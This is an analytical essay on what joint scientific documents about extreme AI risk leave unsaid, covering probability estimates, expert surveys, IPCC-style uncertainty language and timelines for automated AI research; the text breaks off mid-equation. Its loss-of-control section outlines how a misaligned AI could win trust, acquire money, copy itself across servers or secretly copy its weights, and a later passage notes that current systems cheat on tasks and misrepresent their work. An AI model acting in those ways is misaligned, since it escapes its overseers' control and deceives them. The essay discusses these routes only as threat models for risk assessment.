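# What scientific consensus documents on extreme AI risk decline to commit to

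## The documents and what it means to decline to commit

Since 2023, groups of prominent AI scientists have published joint documents on the gravest dangers of advanced AI. The three most important are a 2024 paper in the journal *Science*, the International AI Safety Report (2025 and 2026 editions) and the Singapore Consensus (also 2025 and 2026). Each is a consensus document, a text in which many scientists jointly state what they agree on. Such documents can go further than a short open letter. Heads of AI companies and leading researchers once signed a one-sentence letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but signing it did not oblige them to explain what follows from it. The *Science* paper has several pages for such explanation, and the latest International AI Safety Report has more than two hundred.

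The documents take positions on some questions but not others. They describe harms up to human extinction, yet they give no probability of catastrophe and no firm date for the systems that might cause it. They do not call for an immediate pause in development, set a rule on releasing open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), or judge named companies. How much of this restraint is prudence depends partly on what each group set out to write.

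### Three texts from overlapping circles

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, is the oldest of the documents. It describes the risks expected from coming AI systems and proposes a plan that combines technical research with government oversight. A preprint appeared in October 2023, seven months before the final version. The 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They wrote in their own names and addressed companies, public funders and governments. They call the result a "short consensus paper", but the consensus is among the 25, since the same abstract reports "a lack of consensus" in the wider field about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them.

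The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks, with Bengio as chair. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) came out in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024. The full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Its 96 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The report is written for policymakers and covers what general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) can do, what risks it poses, and what techniques exist to reduce them.

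Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept this arrangement for the second edition, which drew on more than 100 experts. They narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They intended the narrower scope to complement broader assessments, including one by a new United Nations scientific panel. The 40-member panel, which Bengio co-chairs, has since issued a preliminary report, according to The Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

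Governments nominate panel members who comment on a draft of the International AI Safety Report, but governments do not approve the text. The writers decide which comments to accept. Companies also comment, and reviewers of the 2026 edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the 2025 disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. In 2026 the writers softened this to "does not necessarily represent". The contributors therefore jointly endorse the text as, at most, a fair synthesis of the research, which does not require each of them to believe every sentence.

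The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a conference on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It aims to identify research priorities in AI safety, so that money and effort go where scientists from rival companies and countries agree they are needed. Two of the five writing coordinators came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body. A planning committee of eight prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing research agendas. The participants, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government safety institutes, then revised it over several rounds. A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, had participants from 13 countries. The resulting edition, published in July 2026, updates the research agenda and adds a companion volume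 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

The documents share several contributors. Six of the eight members of the 2025 planning committee had signed the *Science* paper. Sören Mindermann, the last name on that paper, was scientific lead of the 2025 International AI Safety Report and helped coordinate the writing in Singapore. Hinton, Russell and Yao served as senior advisers to both editions of the International AI Safety Report. So when the *Science* paper contains a demand that the other two documents lack, a difference in personal conviction is unlikely to be the reason, and the form of the document is a better explanation.

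### Extreme risk and loss of control

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues do not explicitly define extreme risk. They use the term to mean roughly the possibility of very large or irreversible harm from AI, up to large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The International AI Safety Report instead covers "emerging" risks. That term describes where a risk comes from rather than how severe it is, so the 2026 edition discusses online scams and entry-level jobs as well as biological weapons.

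All three documents discuss loss of control. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Tegmark and colleagues define it in almost the same words and distinguish two routes to it: people may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

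The *Science* paper describes how each route would run. Developers train a system with a reward signal, a score of how well it is doing. The score rarely captures everything the developers want, and the training data never cover every situation the system will meet, so the system may end up pursuing an unintended goal. A sufficiently skilled system with such a goal could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers and exploit security holes it had put into computer code. At some point human intervention would stop working. The passive route requires no plotting by the system. As autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, any company or army that insists on checking their decisions falls behind its competitors, so organisations drop the checks and hand over important roles one after another.

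The *Science* paper's definition is slightly stronger than the other two because it refers to losing control "irreversibly", while they require only that there be no clear way to regain it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also ties the severity of an outcome to how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what its operator permits it to do. An AI system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources or secretly copy its own parameters elsewhere, whereas a customer-service chatbot could not.

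### What the documents do commit to

The *Science* paper makes specific demands. In the best known, Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They compare this with an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, but that estimate counts papers, not spending, and they offer no calculation to justify a third over, say, a fifth. Their list of research problems is also broad, running from the inner workings of models to "inclusive AI development", so a company could count a fair amount of existing work towards its third. Still, an outsider with access to the accounts could check whether a company had complied, and few statements in this literature can be checked in that way.

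The paper gives many other numbers. Investment in training the leading models triples each year, AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective annually, and training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient. Technology companies have the cash to scale up their latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. These figures all measure the speed of progress, and the 1 to 3 per cent measures neglect. The paper puts a number on its demand but none on the danger that is supposed to justify it. Instead, it says that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This can justify spending more without a stated probability, because a large enough loss justifies precautions even at modest odds. But it fails if the odds are low enough, so the argument depends on an unstated view of the likelihood.

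Bengio and colleagues also want to shift the burden of proof to developers, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability in an AI model but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a task in one setting may manage it in a slightly different one or after further training. They conclude that regulators should not assume a powerful new system is safe until someone proves it dangerous. The developer should have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and falsifiable claims, that the system's risk is acceptably low. The safety case names the hazards, describes the measures against them and shows that the system will not cross certain red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours agreed to be unacceptable. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and defence software already work this way. Bengio and colleagues add a political argument that people who disagree about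 how powerful AI will become can still agree on safety cases, because a developer can easily show that a weak system is safe, and the requirement is demanding only if the systems turn out strong. They would have governments set the risk thresholds and propose none themselves.

The same plan would give external auditors access from the start of a model's development. They would work on site, have access to the model's internals, and be allowed to train the model further to see what it can be made to do. The aim was to replace a practice in which companies reported the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release.

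Until regulation is complete, they ask companies to make if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a stated safety measure if its tests find a stated capability. The promises should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. These commitments are a private counterpart to the capability triggers that the authors want in law, which take effect when a system can do a specified thing, whatever the date.

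The other two documents discuss the same instruments but do not call for them to be mandatory. Tegmark and colleagues treat safety cases as a subject for research and do not address whether developers should have to submit them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will manage risks as its models improve. They add that such initiatives remain largely voluntary.

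### How far scope explains the silence

Some of this difference follows from what the later groups were asked to do. Bengio states at the outset of the 2025 edition that it "does not recommend specific policies", and the 2026 edition repeats the point in nearly the same words. Tegmark and colleagues cover only technical research and exclude research on AI policy. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus keeps that exclusion and calls itself "not a policy document". A pause in development and a rule on who may publish model weights are both policies, so a call for either would fall outside the stated scope of these documents.

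The division of labour is deliberate. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition of the report he chairs, Bengio said that slow progress in managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Speaking as a researcher rather than as chair, he then said that an international agreement on AI is in the rational interest of the countries concerned. The report takes no position on this.

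But scope does not fully explain why the documents decline to commit. How likely loss of control is and when systems capable of it may arrive are questions of fact and forecast. They fall within the question about risks that the International AI Safety Report was written to answer, and giving a probability would not amount to recommending a policy. The *Science* paper recommends policies on almost every page, including protections for whistleblowers and the registration of large models, so a limit on scope cannot explain why it does not call for an immediate pause.

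### Four kinds of silence

A silence here is a question relevant to a document's subject on which the document takes no definite position. Silences come about in different ways, and some give the reader more information than others.

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy research as outside its subject, which is a scope exclusion. Readers learn only to look elsewhere for answers, and this is harmless as long as someone else has taken up the question.

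In a reported disagreement, the writers say that experts differ and do not choose between them. For example, the chapter on work in the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) reports that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages considerably. The report traces part of the dispute to a factual assumption about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, but takes no position on it. It treats the likelihood of loss of control similarly. Reporting a disagreement can be informative because it shows the range of opinion and sometimes what would settle the matter, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view unless the writers count them.

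A conditional position states what should be done if something happens, without a view on whether or when it will. The *Science* paper states that "if ensuring safety remains too difficult", then "extreme governance measures would be needed" to stop competitors from cutting corners. It does not say whether safety is expected to remain too difficult, who would establish that it had, or what the extreme measures are. Such conditions let people with very different expectations sign the same sentence. How useful the sentence is later depends on how precisely the condition is worded, because anyone can keep saying that a vague condition has not been met.

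The last kind of silence is the bare omission, in which the question does not come up at all. The *Science* paper never mentions whether developers may publish the weights of a powerful model. Its authors want governments to be ready to demand security that withstands state-level hackers, which is pointless once a developer has put the weights online, so the question is closely related to their subject. A bare omission is the hardest silence to interpret because the text gives no way to tell whether the authors disagreed, ran short of space or thought the answer obvious.

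None of these labels settles whether a gap in a document does any harm. A more practical test is whether a decision-maker who accepted the whole document would still be unable to decide something important because of the gap. The test assumes full acceptance in order to set aside ordinary disagreement with the scientists. If the decision would be the same whatever the missing answer was, the gap does no harm, even if it is conspicuous.

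The answer can differ between readers of the same text. A research minister who accepts every sentence of the *Science* paper can move a third of the public AI research budget to safety next year without needing a probability of catastrophe. A regulator who accepts the same sentences while reviewing a developer's safety case has to rule on whether the remaining risk is acceptably low, and the paper contains neither a risk estimate to compare with the developer's nor a threshold for acceptable risk.

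## The probability of catastrophe

The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus do not give regulators a risk estimate or a threshold for acceptable risk either. All three documents discuss likelihood, but their wording differs. Individual scientists give percentages when they speak for themselves.

### How the documents word the risk

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that "unchecked" progress in AI "could culminate in" mass deaths, the loss of the biosphere and even human extinction. "Could" is true of anything with a probability above zero, so a scientist who puts extinction at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in two can both agree with the sentence. "Unchecked" limits the claim to a world in which nobody intervenes, and they don't estimate how likely that world is either. They partly explain the lack of estimates by listing rigorous risk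 assessment of the most advanced systems among the open research problems.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement about likelihood, quoting the first International AI Safety Report. According to that report, expert opinion on loss of control within the next several years "varies greatly": some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe.

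Song and colleagues see this spread as a reason to develop better methods. One candidate is probabilistic risk assessment, in which nuclear and aerospace engineers break an accident into a sequence of failures and estimate the probability of each. Another is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's answers and then estimate again. Song and colleagues note that AI researchers do not yet use such techniques widely. The document contains no such exercise on loss of control, although more than 100 specialists attended the meeting.

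In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues keep the words "varies greatly" but now describe two groups, experts who consider loss of control implausible and experts who think it likely enough to merit attention given its severity. They no longer mention a group that simply considers it likely, or the time frame of "the next several years". Neither edition's sentence gives the number of experts who hold each view, so the change in wording doesn't show that opinion has moderated.

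The 2026 edition gives more detail on why experts disagree. They differ on what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities against people's intentions, and how people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues also list "uncertainty estimation" among the evidence gaps. They add that it remains difficult to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine control that mandatory safeguards would be justified.

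Bengio and colleagues do report experts' estimates on other questions. Their chapter on future capabilities cites a pilot study of whether AI progress might accelerate so much that advances like those of 2018 to 2024 would take two years instead of six. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalist forecasters, gave 8%, which rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Such an acceleration would also be unprecedented, and they say that automated AI research could accelerate loss of control. So they cannot have omitted a probability of catastrophe because of a general objection to subjective probabilities. The omission is also hard to reconcile with their stated purpose, which is to let institutions act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks.

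In the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drop the passage on expert opinion from their section on loss of control. They call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They hope to make it more concrete by measuring components, such as whether an AI system can copy itself, resist shutdown or improve the software that surrounds it. They caution that such results are early evidence about particular abilities and do not show that current systems could cause full loss of control. They are bolder on misuse and write that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years", but they still don't attach a probability to that claim.

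### Percentages from individuals

Hinton signed the *Science* paper and advised on both editions of the International AI Safety Report. In September 2026 he told BBC Newsnight that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the risk that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it." He had earlier told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

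Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes nearly the same words from the BBC interview and notes that they echoed a comment an Anthropic scientist made the day before. The scientist was presumably Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and had publicly put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Hinton may have been accepting a figure already in circulation, so it would be a mistake to count the two statements as independent estimates.

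Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes of "a meaningful risk" that rapid acceleration in AI leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In the press, Inc. Russia (2026) gives his September estimates of this risk as 4% within one year and 15% within three, and adds that he admits they are subjective. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) also reports the 15%.

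Christiano's estimates were higher by November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his one-year estimate, and *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his three-year estimate, which applies if AI labs fail to take proactive steps. Much of the increase from September's 15% may come from that added condition, because the September figure presumably allowed for some chance that the labs would act. Christiano also now calls the event "takeover", by which he means that AI systems decide what happens on Earth instead of people.

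A third figure from November is easy to confuse with these. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If it rests on the same assumptions as the 10% for a takeover within a year, he thinks such a system, once built, would have a roughly 30% chance of taking over.

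The estimates also cover different periods. To allow a rough comparison, the last column gives the constant yearly risk that would produce each figure, which is 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n) for a probability p over n years. None of these people claims that the risk is the same every year, so the column shows only the scale of the differences.

| Estimate | Event and period | Stated probability | Equivalent yearly risk |
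|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction within 30 years | 10–20% | 0.4–0.7% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Extinction within 10 years | 10% | about 1% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within 3 years | 15% | about 5% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover within 3 years if labs take no proactive steps | near 50% | about 21% |

Hinton's "10%" of 2026 describes a higher yearly risk than the "10 to 20%" that La Nouvelle Tribune reports he gave in 2024. In November 2026, the same outlet quoted him as saying he planned to pass Christiano's warning on to a group of government leaders that Friday. Policymakers hear individual scientists' estimates whether or not the consensus documents contain any, and they hear them without the range of other experts' opinions.

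### What surveys show

Hinton's figure is higher than the typical answer in the best-known large survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). The survey covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. It ran in October 2023, so respondents had not seen the systems that prompted the warnings of 2026.

In one version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. The median was 10% in a version that named human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause, and 5% in a version that kept the general wording but covered only the next 100 years. Depending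 on the version, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

The results for the first two versions are inconsistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause catastrophe, so catastrophe through loss of control cannot be more probable than catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet the median for the narrower event was twice as high. Different respondents answered each version, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. If a few words can double the median, we can learn little from a difference between 5% and 10% in this survey.

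Publishing AI research is also no evidence of skill at forecasting. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared specialists with superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. After participants had exchanged arguments for several months, with incentives to persuade each other, the AI specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The discussion had done little to narrow the gap. The specialists knew more about the technology, and the superforecasters had better records on short-term questions about politics and economics, but neither group has a record on questions like this one.

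### The language of climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has written rules for reporting uncertain findings to governments. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea et al., 2010) sets out the version now in use. These rules are the best-known example of calibrated language, in which words such as "likely" have fixed ranges of probability.

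| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may base a likelihood on statistics, models or elicited expert judgement, so a lack of past cases does not by itself prevent them from using the scale.

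A second scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is different from probability. A person can have very high confidence that a fair die is unlikely to land on six, because the reasons for saying so are excellent. The claim that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction also describes an unlikely event, but the reasons behind it are poor. Hinton's two remarks to the BBC reflect this distinction, since he gave a likelihood and then said he had very little confidence in it.

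The guidance does not require a probability for every finding. Where scientists understand the underlying processes poorly, authors give only the ratings for evidence and agreement. With better knowledge, authors may state the direction of a change, then its order of magnitude, then a range, and finally a probability. Under the guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and explain why they present them.

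Under these rules, loss of control would probably get "limited evidence, low agreement" and no likelihood, which is close to "varies greatly". But a government could compare that rating with those for other risks and other years. When a new edition dropped a group of experts from the description, the writers would have had to decide whether the rating had changed and why. The opening pages of the 2026 International AI Safety Report explain its scope, process and structure, but they give no probability ranges for words such as "likely" and "plausible".

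The IPCC's scale is also too coarse at the low end for this purpose. Its lowest band runs from zero to 1%, so "exceptionally unlikely" could describe both a risk of one in 110 and a risk of one in a million. This hardly matters for most climate findings, but for human extinction the difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) has finer bands at the low end. It uses five likelihood classes (below 0.2%, 0.2 to 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 25%, and above 25%) and puts a pandemic in the 5 to 25% class. The classes are wide enough for officials to commit to an order of magnitude without claiming to know the exact figure.

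### How readers take words and numbers

The scale works only if readers interpret its words as the authors intend. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, others could consult the table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence. People who saw only the words often gave figures outside the official ranges, and the table did little to correct this. Their answers also varied with their existing views on climate change. Printing the ranges in the sentences brought answers closer to the definitions.

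Budescu and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), with 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, interpreting "very likely" as less than 90% and "very unlikely" as more than 10%. Adding the numerical range next to the term brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's intended meaning in all the samples.

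This tendency to read probability terms as closer to 50% than intended matters more for AI than for most climate findings, because the disputed probabilities of extinction are mostly low, and readers tend to overestimate low probabilities. A panel that called extinction "very unlikely" without giving a range could leave the public with a higher estimate than its members held. "Varies greatly" constrains readers even less, and if they interpret it as Budescu's volunteers interpreted the IPCC's terms, some will read their existing beliefs into it.

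Scientists may fear that readers will trust them less if they give wide ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, on topics including unemployment, migration and global warming. Participants read a figure on its own, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. In one experiment, the researchers varied a live article on the BBC News website. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

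The experiments do not settle the question for AI risk, because they used fairly narrow ranges for measured quantities, such as the number of unemployed people. A statement that the chance of extinction lies between 0.1% and 20% is not based on measurement, and readers might reasonably conclude that the experts do not know. That conclusion would be accurate, and the experiments provide no evidence that describing the uncertainty vaguely protects trust better than stating it in figures.

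### The case against a number

The simplest objection to estimating the probability of catastrophe is that there is no base rate. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, but nobody has observed a civilisation that built machines more capable than itself. Analysts can borrow a reference class, but the estimate then depends largely on which one they choose. Comparing AI to past technologies makes extinction seem unlikely, while comparing it to species that met a more intelligent competitor makes extinction seem common.

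Testing AI systems does not fill this gap. Bengio and colleagues explain in the second Singapore Consensus that the worst behaviour testers find in a model is only a lower bound on the worst it could do. Established methods cannot give high-confidence estimates of worst-case risk.

Experts also disagree about which model to derive a probability from. The three sources of disagreement in the 2026 International AI Safety Report can be treated as a chain in which AI systems gain the necessary abilities, tend to use those abilities against people, and are deployed where they can do irreparable harm. For illustration, an optimist who gives these steps probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10% arrives at 0.2% overall, while a pessimist who gives them 80%, 50% and 50% arrives at 20%. Their estimates differ by at most a factor of five on any single step, but their conclusions differ by a factor of 100. The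 average of the two conclusions, about 10%, is a figure that neither person believes and neither model produces.

Another worry is false precision. Once a panel of scientists publishes "7%", newspapers will repeat it as if somebody had measured it, and a change to 8% in the next edition will look like news. A single figure also doesn't show the assumptions about human behaviour behind it. Christiano's estimates differ greatly depending on whether AI labs take precautions, and a panel that published one number would have to guess how governments would respond to its own report.

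These are good reasons against publishing a single figure, but they apply much less to publishing the distribution of experts' views. A panel could ask its contributors, separately and anonymously, for the probability of a precisely defined event within a stated period, both with and without new safeguards. It could then publish the median, the middle half of the answers and the extremes, together with the main reasons people gave. Readers could still see the optimistic and pessimistic views, and the contributors' estimates for each step would show which disagreement matters most. The statement would describe what experts believe, so it could be accurate even if most of them turned out to be wrong. The 2026 International AI Safety Report already does something similar when it gives the different medians of AI specialists and superforecasters on faster progress.

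The Grace survey shows the limits of the proposal. Wording affects the answers, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. A panel can reduce these problems by testing several wordings and asking all its members, but its organisers still have to choose those members, and the median would probably move if they invited more safety researchers or more economists. They should therefore publish the whole spread and describe who took part. The spread would still be more informative than "varies greatly", which also depends on a choice of experts but doesn't let the reader examine that choice.

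### When a decision depends on the number

A missing probability can determine whether a measure against catastrophe is worth its cost. If a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, the expected loss is pL. A measure that removes a share r of the risk saves rpL on average, so it is worth its cost C if rpL is greater than C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(rL).

The next table is an illustration, not an estimate of any real policy. Costs and losses are in years of world output. In the main case, the catastrophe would cause a loss of ten years of output, and the measure would halve the risk. The two columns on the right each change one assumption.

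| Cost of the measure, as a share of one year's world output | Main case: L = 10 years, r = 1/2 | Larger loss: L = 100 years, r = 1/2 | Weaker measure: L = 10 years, r = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | p above 0.02% | p above 0.002% | p above 0.2% |
| 5% | p above 1% | p above 0.1% | p above 10% |
| 50% | p above 10% | p above 1% | never worthwhile |

In the main case, a measure that costs 0.1% of a year's output pays for itself if the risk is above one in 5,000. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is 19 times that threshold, and every other estimate mentioned here is higher. Someone who accepts any of these estimates should support the measure, so settling which one is right would not change the decision.

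At a cost of 5%, the threshold is 1%. The specialists in the 2022 tournament were above it and the superforecasters below it, so the decision now depends on which group one believes. At a cost of 50%, the threshold is 10%, and AI researchers split almost evenly, with between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents giving at least that figure. The decision then depends even on the method of averaging, because the survey's median of 5% is below the threshold and its mean of about 16% is above it. For a decision-maker who gives every respondent equal weight, the mean is the relevant figure, because expected loss is proportional to the probability. The result is therefore sensitive to the minority who gave very high answers.

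These comparisons are rough because the estimates cover different events and periods. The formula also ignores risk aversion and the value of waiting for better evidence. And p must be the probability of catastrophe without the measure in question. For judging whether AI labs should take precautions, Christiano's conditional figure of nearly 50% is therefore a better input than his 15%, which presumably allowed for some chance that they would. Most surveys ask for a single probability that covers cases both with and without precautions.

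The table also shows that p deserves no more attention than the other unknowns. The threshold rises tenfold if a measure removes a twentieth of the risk instead of half, and falls tenfold if the loss is ten times as large. People who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent would increase the loss by far more than that. Two ministers who agree on the probability could still disagree on the policy because one doubts it would work.

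Many of the measures the *Science* paper calls for can be justified without estimating the probability of catastrophe. Protection for whistleblowers, registration of large models, independent audits and more public money for safety research all cost little compared with world output, so they are worthwhile even at very small probabilities if they reduce the risk noticeably. Some other rules respond to events, and a company can obey them without any view of how probable those events are. For example, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, report and respond to.

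Very expensive or restrictive measures do require a probability estimate, or at least agreement on whether the probability exceeds some threshold. A long halt to developing the most advanced systems could be one such measure if it meant giving up large economic gains. A panel could be useful without agreeing on a best estimate if it reported, for example, that four-fifths of its members put the risk above 1% and half put it above 10%. This would support a moderately expensive measure but leave the most expensive one in dispute.

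Regulators who approve individual systems need a number most directly, because they can't apply a standard of "acceptably low" risk until someone says how low. In aviation, where safety cases are routine, regulators require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret for large aircraft as about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work towards that figure because they have failure rates for components. AI developers have nothing comparable yet, so their regulators may have to use proxies, such as a ban on deploying a model that can copy itself to outside servers. Setting such a proxy still requires a judgement about risk, since someone has to decide that this ability is too dangerous and a slightly weaker one is not.

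*The Loss of Control Playbook* reports that a bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of several kinds of AI incident, including loss of control. If it becomes law, officials will have to make the assessment that the scientists' joint documents do not make, and decide which experts to ask, about what event and over what period.

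## When dangerous systems will arrive

The scientists' joint documents contain few dates, and a probability of catastrophe is hard to use without a time period. Most of the dates concern particular harms, such as cyberattacks, and hardly any concern general or superhuman AI. The *Science* paper instead proposes rules that would take effect when AI systems reach a stated level of ability, whenever that happens.

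### Dates in the documents

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the *Science* paper that "we must take seriously the possibility" of highly powerful general systems "within the current decade or the next". The paper came out in May 2024, so the window is up to about sixteen years long. This is not a forecast, because people can take seriously a possibility they consider improbable. The systems would outperform people "across many critical domains", but the authors do not list the domains, so readers could later disagree about whether such a system already existed. The authors also convey urgency by writing that AI "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges", but no later event could show that "soon" was wrong.

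The first Singapore Consensus gives no date of its own. In the second edition, from July 2026, the contributors expect cyber disruption "within months" and think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. Only the cyber claim is easy to check, because it will be wrong if no such disruption has occurred by the end of 2027. Almost any outcome is compatible with the claim that a biological attack "may be possible" within "years".

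The contributors probably gave dates for these harms because researchers can already measure some of the abilities involved. The contributors report that new AI models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, and that models outperform PhD-level experts on some tests of biological and chemical misuse. But no accepted test measures how close a system is to surpassing people in general ability.

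The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes a range of paths for the speed of AI progress through 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, without choosing one. None of the paths includes a year in which systems would become dangerous.

### A date for automated research

Chan, Winter and colleagues published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September 2026. The paper gives a more specific date and examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Seven of the 22 had also signed the *Science* paper.

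The authors write that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends suggest" that AI systems will automate "months-long AI R&D projects" by mid-2028. They expect much more automation over the next few years and add that "even full automation within this timeframe should be taken seriously". The abstract more firmly describes AI systems as "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". The authors therefore disagree little about the direction of change, and they hedge most in the one sentence that gives a year.

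The extrapolation uses estimates of models' time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 they have doubled about every three months.

Much depends on the faster trend. Suppose that in September 2026 the best systems can do tasks that take a person one working day, which is within the "hours to days" range given for AI research. If task length doubles every three months, it will double seven times by mid-2028, 21 months later, and the systems will be able to do tasks of 128 working days, or about six months of work. If it doubles every seven months, they will reach only eight working days by mid-2028 and won't reach 128 until autumn 2030.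 An error in the starting point matters less. If the systems start at half a day instead of a whole day, they reach 128 days just three months later on the fast trend.

Current systems still have weaknesses that the trend does not capture. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that success on benchmarks may not make researchers more productive. But they also cite Anthropic's figures for its own research and development, which show that the share AI did by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

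The authors do not give a date for an intelligence explosion, but they do calculate how fast progress might accelerate after AI had taken over all the research. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. They assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

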